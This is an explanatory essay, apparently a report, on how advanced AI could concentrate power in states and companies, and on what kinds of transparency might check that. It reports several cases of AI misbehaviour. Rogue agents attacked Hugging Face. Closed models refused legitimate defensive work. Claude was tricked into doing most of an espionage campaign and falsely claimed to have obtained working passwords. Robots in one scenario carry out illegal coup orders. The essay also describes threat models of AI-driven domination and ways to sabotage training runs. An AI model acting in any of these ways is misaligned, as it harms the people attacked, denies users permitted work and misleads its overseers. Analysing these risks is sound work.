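# AI as an instrument of power for states and corporations, and transparency as a safeguard

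## Who controls advanced AI, and what transparency means

Governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch their citizens or direct their weapons, and companies can use it to influence customers or weaken competitors. Only a handful of organisations can build the most capable systems, and researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed many ways to restrain them. Transparency is among the most common proposals, but the word covers practices ranging from publishing a model's test scores to releasing the whole model for free. Someone who favours one of these practices may have good reasons to oppose another.

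### The ingredients of a frontier model

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on examples rather than from rules that programmers write. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable at a given time, such as the latest versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Building one requires computing power ("compute"), data and skilled staff, who are scarce and expensive. The computing power comes from many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The data consists of huge collections of text, code and images, supplemented with material that other models generate.

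Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, attributed 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. The paper behind that analysis, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Both that company-wide bill and a single billion-dollar training run are far beyond a university's means.

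The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an advanced AI model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. Much of the rest went on finding out which methods work. A competitor who learned those methods from the leader could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost, so every leading company has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret.

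Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count, which misses some chips. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models but own very little of the hardware they use, Epoch AI notes. They depend on renting it from cloud companies, some of which are also their rivals. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the 71% is a share of all the compute that could be used to build frontier models, which is more than is currently used to build them.

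Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*. Whoever holds the weights can run and modify the model. Everyone else has to use it through the holder's app or a paid connection, on the holder's terms. Two kinds of written instruction shape what the model does. A *model specification* describes how the developer intends the model to behave and whose instructions it should follow. A *system prompt* contains standing instructions that an operator, such as a bank running a customer-service assistant, gives the model before a user's conversation begins, and users usually don't see it.

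A developer can also use a model inside its own organisation before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called *internal deployment*, and it matters here because outsiders may not know that the model exists. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that companies already deploy some models that the public cannot use.

### Three practices under one name

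*Public disclosure* means publishing information about a model or its use. *Restricted disclosure* means giving information or access only to chosen overseers, such as regulators, legislators or auditors. *Open release* means publishing the model itself or its training data, which gives others capability as well as information.

Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. If it publishes the test results, everyone learns roughly how good the model is. Software firms learn that they should fix flaws quickly, and legislators learn that there is something to regulate. Criminals and hostile states learn that such a model is possible. But none of them can use the model to find flaws, and they all have to take the company's word for the results.

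An auditor with inside access to the company could check that word by running the model with its safety filters off, reading records of its training, and asking which employees use it and for what. Some of what the auditor learns would be dangerous to publish, so the public gets only a conclusion and has to trust the auditor's competence and independence.

If the company publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough hardware can find flaws to repair or exploit. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company cannot recall the copies. An auditor could also have learned things that the weights don't show, such as what the company does with the model internally and whether it is keeping a better one.

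An incident from the summer of 2026 shows that published information about a model is no substitute for having the model itself. Rogue AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that Hugging Face turned to closed frontier models for help, but their built-in guardrails blocked the defensive work as well. The company defended itself with GLM, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

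GLM is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer publishes its data and training code. An *open-source model* comes with its weights, its training code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Companies and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* objects to this because people who receive only the weights inherit the developer's design decisions as defaults and may be unable to audit or adapt the system fully. For example, someone who suspects that a developer trained an open-weight model to favour one political party can test its behaviour freely, but cannot inspect the training data that might prove it unless the developer has published it.

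### Weaponisation and the two claims

*Weaponisation* here means the deliberate use of AI to gain or keep power over others, whether by violence, surveillance, persuasion, economic pressure or denial of access. The definition requires human intent, so it excludes accidents and actions that AI systems take on their own, such as the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of the harm done.

The first claim to test is that control of advanced AI can give a few actors dangerous power. 80,000 Hours argues that large undertakings have always needed many people, who had to be persuaded to take part, but a small group with a big enough AI workforce would no longer need them. If a few actors also keep control of the best systems, they could end up making most of the important decisions. At the extreme, one actor would hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. 80,000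 Hours also gives reasons why none of this may happen. Cheaper ways to build capable models could increase the number of frontier companies, those who are behind could catch up, and commercial competition could keep giving ordinary people access to better models.

The other claim is that disclosure reduces this danger. It does not follow from the first, because concentrated AI could be as dangerous as the pessimists think even if disclosure did not reduce the danger or made it worse.

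### How experts rank the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to describe what they expected over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic norms.

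Power centralization ranked fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, but it was practically tied with the three risks ahead of it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks), which all scored 3.49. The experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were, with a 95% interval from 12% to 25%. If they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11%. The same precautions lowered the estimate for competitive dynamics from about 17% to 7%, so the experts seem to have thought power centralization was harder to fix. When asked which three risks worried them most, 23.5% of the experts included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

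These numbers reflect the beliefs of people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than their peers. They add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Power centralization was one of the risks the panel disagreed about more, because it has no historical base rate. The category is also wider than weaponisation, since it includes the unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, which could happen without anyone trying to dominate others. An expert who pictured a $100 billion loss would have chosen the same top level of the scale as one who pictured a permanent dictatorship.

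The survey is relevant only to the claim about danger. Saeri and colleagues mention transparency requirements among the tools that could in principle correct developers' incentives, but they did not ask the experts which remedies would work.

### OpenAI's case for openness, and its retreat

The best-known early argument that openness in AI guards against concentrated power came from the founders of OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins in May 2015, with Sam Altman telling Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. A month later he proposed building it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Fear of Google was central, and Fortune (2026), reporting on the trial of Musk's lawsuit against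 OpenAI, describes the two men spending weeks on the prospect of AI falling into the hands of profit-seeking giants.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the day of the launch with the phrase "as is possible safely", a qualification that OpenAI's own page now lacks.

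Greg Brockman, one of the founders, explained the reasoning to a fact-checker at the magazine *Wired* in March 2016. He wrote that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Musk had told the journalist Steven Levy much the same at the launch, in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*. He said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number.

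The argument holds only if capabilities are roughly equal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, objected on this point three weeks after the launch. He wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk (Internal Tech Emails shows his signature, which other copies black out). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, conceded much of this to his colleagues. He reasoned that if there were a "hard takeoff", a sudden and very rapid leap in an AI's abilities, and if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had overwhelming amounts of hardware. He thought it would make sense to become less open as the technology matured. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being "for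 recruitment purposes", he added, and Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever had identified a weakness in the case for openness, which is that publishing the science shares the know-how but not the chips, so those with the most hardware gain the most from it. But secrecy also favours those with the most hardware if the organisation keeping the secret is one of them. Which policy is safer depends on who already has the chips, who lacks only the know-how, and how far one trusts them.

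OpenAI soon set out to acquire a large amount of computing hardware. In emails that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever reported in June 2017 that the smallest competitive computing cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. His plan the next month included the line "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which is hard to reconcile with spreading AI evenly. The founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year and, to raise it, a for-profit company. They still worried about concentrated power, but their concern had shifted from how widely the technology would spread to who would govern the company that held it. They refused Musk's demand for control, and in an email quoted by Futurism, Sutskever told him that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task).

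Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the non-profit's annual tax filings and found that in 2018 it dropped a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2, citing spam and offensive output among other concerns, and released them nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, then published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. RedMonk doubts that safety explains the industry's turn towards closed models, and points to the money that companies can make from scarcity. Both motives appear in OpenAI's own emails, and outsiders have difficulty telling them apart because either could lead a company to keep its models closed.

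OpenAI (2024) defended the change in its response to Musk's lawsuit by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's answer, "Yup". The company argued that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI, and that it was spreading the benefits through widely available products, including a free version that hundreds of millions of people used. Because OpenAI keeps the weights, those people can use the model only as long as the company lets them.

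## How a lead in AI becomes an advantage over rivals

Sutskever's plan to "lock down" a hardware advantage makes sense only if being ahead in AI brings something that rivals cannot soon get for themselves. In most industries, rivals soon catch up by copying the product or hiring away the engineers. People who expect AI to be different usually argue in four steps. First, somebody gets a lead, which is a safe assumption because somebody is always ahead. Second, they use their AI to speed up AI research, and the lead grows. This works only if a shortage of research labour is what holds AI back, and if rivals can't copy discoveries as fast as the leader makes them. Third, the leader uses its better AI to gain strength, such as new weapons, skilled hacking, effective propaganda or a faster-growing economy. This assumes that better AI wins contests against opponents who already have armies and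 factories. Finally, the leader uses its strength to stop the others from catching up, provided that it is willing to do so and that nobody stops it first.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of this argument a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). The 2023 paper uses a more specific test: an actor must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A country that could black out its rival's cities but couldn't find the rival's nuclear submarines would fail that test.

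KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised Bostrom's reasoning for an online reading group. Leading projects in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. A few months hardly matter if takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else has started. Even a second project that starts its takeoff before the first has finished could be far less capable when the first finishes, because progress accelerates during takeoff.

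AI capability alone isn't enough to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace points out that copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone this advantage, if different parties controlled the copies. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. Having the advantage is also different from using it to create a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2017) defines as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. He notes that many people's wishes could shape such an order. A singleton could be a tyranny or a world federation.

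*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which sets out to refute Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, objects that the book never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified. This is a problem for an argument about how large gaps in intelligence are and how fast they grow.

### AI that speeds up AI research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. AI still contributes too little to research to noticeably speed up the total. Once it contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort should grow at close to AI's pace.

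This estimate draws on several trends. The computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, and improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three, though that figure is Anthropic's informal guess. Together, these trends improve the best models about as much as a more than 30-fold yearly increase in computation would. MacAskill concludes that AI will probably deliver a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

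*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI, describes the same process from the point of view of national security. Suppose one AI could do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Then 10,000 copies of it would be equivalent to a million researchers. The paper assumes they would speed up research only tenfold overall, which would still produce ten years of progress in one year.

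A tenfold speed-up from a million artificial researchers allows for large bottlenecks. MacAskill expects fast progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower progress where experiments are expensive. AI research relies partly on experiments, which need chips. Much of OpenAI's compute already went to such experiments in 2024, and a million artificial researchers would soon have more ideas than they had chips to test them on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports the usual answer, that AI would also speed up the design and production of chips. That may be right, but making more chips would still require building factories.

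### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose that the length of task AI can do, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A developer *m* months ahead can then handle tasks 2^(*m*/4) times as long as its rival can, which is twice as long for a four-month lead and eight times as long for a twelve-month lead. These factors stay the same as long as both developers keep doubling at the same rate, so fast progress alone does not widen a lead.

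Now suppose that AI starts to speed up the research of the developer who is four months ahead, cutting its doubling time to two months. If the rival continues at the old pace, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16 within a year. But the rival will reach the same point four months later. If its research then speeds up in the same way, the leader's advantage settles at a factor of 4, and its lead remains four months. For a small lead to become insurmountable, something has to keep the rival from getting the same boost. The rival might run out of chips, or the leader might act against it during those four months.

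Whether a lead by a factor of 2 or 8 yields any power depends on whether an important task falls between what the leader's AI can do and what the rival's can. Suppose the leader's AI can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the rival's can do tasks that take 8. If breaking into a well-guarded network takes a skilled person 12 hours, only the leader can automate it. If it takes 4 hours, both can, and if it takes 200, neither can. Even when a task falls in the gap, the rival may be able to split it up or have human experts do the hard parts.

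A leader can also lose its advantage when rivals learn from open-weight models, which trail the closed ones, or steal its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and one of the best-known believers in a decisive lead, wants American laboratories to improve their security drastically because they would lose their lead if someone stole their model weights, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power, and that breakthroughs lead to domination only when one side alone has them.

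### The same argument applied to companies

A company can get ahead of its competitors without an explosion in research. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra explain why economics alone may favour a few large AI developers. Developing a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so a developer with many customers has a lower cost per customer. A general-purpose model also serves many markets. And a developer can use its current AI to build the next one, so research feedback adds to its business advantage. None of this has yet produced a monopoly, and Korinek and Vipra describe competition among the leading developers as fierce.

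Anthropic made a stronger claim in a pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch. The company told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Because the deck was meant to raise money, it is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted investors to believe than of what will happen.

A company would need a much larger lead to dominate the world than to beat other companies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting view to KatjaGrace's post, calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. Budgets have grown since 2014, and Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, or about $40 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, a company with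 that budget would need about a 250-fold jump. If productivity doubled every four months, that would still require a 32-month lead.

One reader of the post replied that outmatching the world's armies might be enough, so nobody needs to outproduce the whole world. Christiano thought a dominant company would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. Unlike a state, a company depends on a government to protect its data centres, and KatjaGrace's summary notes that large powers who see an intelligence explosion coming may want to take control of the project. The company also has to sell its technology to earn money from it, which spreads the capability.

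### Cyberattacks as a test of conversion

Hacking may show early signs of AI capability becoming an advantage over rivals, because it needs no new factories. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and gave it the work in small, innocent-looking pieces. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. The campaign had about thirty targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few decisions per target. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

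This is evidence that AI can replace much of the skilled labour in an attack. It only weakly supports the claim that the benefit goes to whoever leads in AI, because the attackers used an American company's model until the company noticed and banned their accounts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures similar skills under controlled conditions. In one test, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated corporate network. With the same computing budget per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Larger budgets helped, and the best run reached 22 steps. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, later finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. This improvement took less than two years, and it fits the idea that a lead of several months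 can be the difference between completing an attack and getting stuck. But the simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders. A real intelligence agency would also face targets that use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four controlled experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

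They went to some trouble to give the humans a fair chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best persuaders in most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still won against every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
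| Top performers of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and limited its messages to human length. The unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate.

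In the fourth experiment, an AI and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm tried to get participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

But the effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also vanished after about four and a half months. A government or party that wanted to change many minds would have to reach people repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that getting people's attention has long been the harder part of mass persuasion. Their participants were paid and had agreed to the conversation.

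The study also compares AI with humans rather than one AI with another. Its models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so at least four companies and their customers already had the technology. An actor with a persuasive AI would have a clear advantage over a rival without one. But a race between near-equals depends on how much a somewhat better model would help against a rival with a slightly older one, and nobody knows how much that is.

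### Could AI defeat a nuclear power?

The argument is dangerous mainly in its military version. Aschenbrenner claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He thinks AGI could arrive by 2027 and lead to superintelligence about a year later. These systems would speed up every field of science and technology, and armies without them would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

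Aschenbrenner says nuclear weapons would not protect states that lose the AI race. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He would use this advantage to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it agreed not to build rival systems. In a critical response, Lawfare notes that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

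Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority over nuclear-armed rivals. With *subnuclear dominance*, a state could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, perhaps through a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A *strategic monopoly* would remove that fear. To get one, a state would need something like sensors that reveal every submarine, a way to find all mobile missile launchers, or a defence that stops missiles after launch. It would also need to be very sure that the technology worked, because a single surviving submarine can destroy several cities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War and never built one that could stop every missile.

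They also liken a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who overran the Aztec empire. Readers of KatjaGrace's post had already argued about the Spanish conquests. Some objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. Both points seem right, but they mean that technology explains less of the Spaniards' success than it would have to for the comparison to hold.

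### Rivals who refuse to wait

A country that expected to lose everything would have little reason to let the leader finish its project. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), on this observation. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this strategy, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether they fear that it will succeed or that its developers will lose control of their AI.

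The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with the training data or quietly degrade a training run, whose results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. If that failed, the attackers could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying data centres would make them take three to five times as long to build and would still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM is already the default situation between the superpowers.

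A lead in AI large enough to be decisive may also be large enough to provoke an attack, which would undermine the usual argument for dominance. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this to argue against racing at all. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions hold, rivals will reason the same way, and the race will raise the risk of a war between great powers.

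Sabotage might fail, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, but North Korea has nuclear weapons anyway. The same paper says that a stable standoff requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that such a standoff would last, because AI could improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage became infeasible. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

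Rivals also need to know when to act, but a project that improves its AI with software alone might look from outside like a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that no one attacks an ordinary data centre by mistake.

### Turnover at the top and slow adoption

So far, no AI developer seems to have gained a runaway lead. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index, and the top place on it changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Developers with the best model didn't stay ahead for long, even though all of them were using AI in their own work by the end of that period.

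Someone who believes in the runaway lead can answer that turnover at the top is to be expected before the feedback becomes strong. Human researchers remain a limit until AI can do the research itself rather than help with it. Some of the turnover also comes from release dates, since a company may top the index because it published first, while a competitor was using something better internally. The lead also moves among a few companies with enormous computing power, so a country without such a company is no better off when the lead passes from one American laboratory to another.

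Slow adoption is a further obstacle. A general with a brilliant drone design still needs a factory to build it, soldiers trained to use it, and a parliament willing to pay for it. MacAskill accepts that human institutions will not speed up along with the technology. But slow adoption also hinders defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and water systems can go years without security updates, partly because operators can't easily shut the systems down to install them. A state months ahead in hacking could use AI running in its own data centres to attack such systems long before it had reorganised its army or its victim had repaired its software.

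## How AI lets leaders rule with fewer people

A government far behind in AI development can still use AI against its own population. The main obstacle to abusing power has always been the need for other people's cooperation. A president who wants to jail an opponent illegally needs an officer to make the arrest, a guard to hold the prisoner and a judge to allow it, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. An executive with a dishonest plan also depends on staff, who can leak it or resign. Most people obey most of the time, but a leader planning something outrageous can't know in advance who will refuse.

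In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a state television editor, Marina Ovsyannikova, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) contrasts her protest with an October 2024 remark by Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, that some of RT's anchors did not exist, needed no salary and would never get arrested. AI-generated anchors also cannot protest on air as Ovsyannikova did.

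### Loyalty against competence

Autocrats have usually dealt with unreliable subordinates by choosing people for loyalty. A general talented enough to win wars is also well placed to lead a coup, so a dictator who fears one promotes mediocre people, and ends up with an army and a civil service that handle crises badly. Political scientists call this the *loyalty-competence trade-off*. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that AI could ease it by letting a ruler watch capable subordinates so closely that they have little chance to shirk or plot, or by letting the ruler give their jobs to machines.

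China has tried using AI to watch its own officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal inspectors built a system that its developers called Zero Trust, which Chen described in the *South China Morning Post* in early 2019 (*Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*). The system cross-referenced more than 150 government databases and mapped each official's relatives and friends. If one of them bought a car, bid for a public contract or suddenly had more savings, it estimated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if that probability passed a set threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built a road that the government had paid for.

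From 2012 onwards, Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The experiment covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country, and its designers chose poor and remote places to avoid provoking powerful bureaucrats. Several local governments switched it off anyway. An inspector in Ningxiang, one of the few places still using it, told Chen that his agency was under enormous pressure. Other officials asked what law allowed a computer to read confidential databases.

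The officials whom Zero Trust monitored also controlled its data and could turn it off. That lesson is better supported than the possibility raised in the headline of Chen's article, that the system was too efficient to survive. The evidence for that possibility is thin, because it comes largely from unnamed researchers who worked on the system, and the local governments did not answer questions. Zero Trust covered about 1% of the country and accounted for about 0.6% of the more than 1.4 million party members and government employees China disciplined over roughly the same period. It therefore isn't obvious that the system caught more people than ordinary inspectors did, though the comparison is crude, since poor counties may have fewer officials and less to steal.

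The Chinese government has kept using AI to look for corruption. In January 2025, Xi Jinping called for more anti-corruption tools, and inspectors in Zhejiang province detained an administrator, Feng Jiang, after AI flagged several public tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. New guidelines tell agencies to use AI to look for bid-rigging. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a wider campaign that uses newer tools such as DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

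### Facial recognition and unrest

Governments can watch citizens as well as officials, and the evidence on watching citizens is much better. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security agencies, such as police forces, and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

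Police bought more of this AI after unrest. An increase of about 18 unrest events in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) in one quarter was associated with roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. These are increases of one standard deviation in unrest and 0.20 standard deviations in purchases.

Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Troubled places buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather. They let a statistical procedure pick out the local conditions that made unrest more likely on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they asked whether the same weather produced less unrest where police already owned more facial recognition. With all quantities in standard deviations from the average, the result was approximately:

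effect of unrest-prone weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of police AI)

Such weather raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no measurable effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. These findings count against the explanation that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

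The baseline estimate for AI without cameras is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it reaches the usual 5% level when the analysis controls for local income, population and government revenue together. Prefectures did not get facial recognition at random, so some other difference between heavy buyers and the rest may still explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

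Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Within two years of their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, suppliers had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, many for commercial customers, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression was therefore paying for better AI, some of which went to other governments.

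### AI that obeys one person

All of these systems still relied on people to make arrests. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen if AI replaced those people too. Its scenarios require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. The systems would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and some would have to control robots that can do a soldier's job. There is broad disagreement about whether and when AI will get that far. Forethought reports that many researchers and industry leaders believe it could plausibly happen within five or ten years, and considers the prospect likely enough to be worth studying. It estimates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies. It also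 cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though no robot can yet match people at every physical task.

The most overt way to remove the human check is *singular loyalty*, building AI systems to obey one leader or a small group. A head of state could demand it in the army or the civil service, as could a chief executive inside an AI company. The AI must be good enough to take over the jobs, and the institution must be willing to hand them over.

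AI systems can enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they were deployed. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and there is great pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first if the two conflict. Years later, the president gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

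Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because lawmakers and the press would scrutinize armed robots and demand that they follow the law. But it is hard to specify what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping them legal. A robot that could stop a coup would instead have to judge orders and sometimes refuse them, even when a commander insists they are lawful. Generals have good reason to dislike that, since a robot that wrongly refuses an order in battle could get people killed. A plotter would also not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

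### AI with a hidden master

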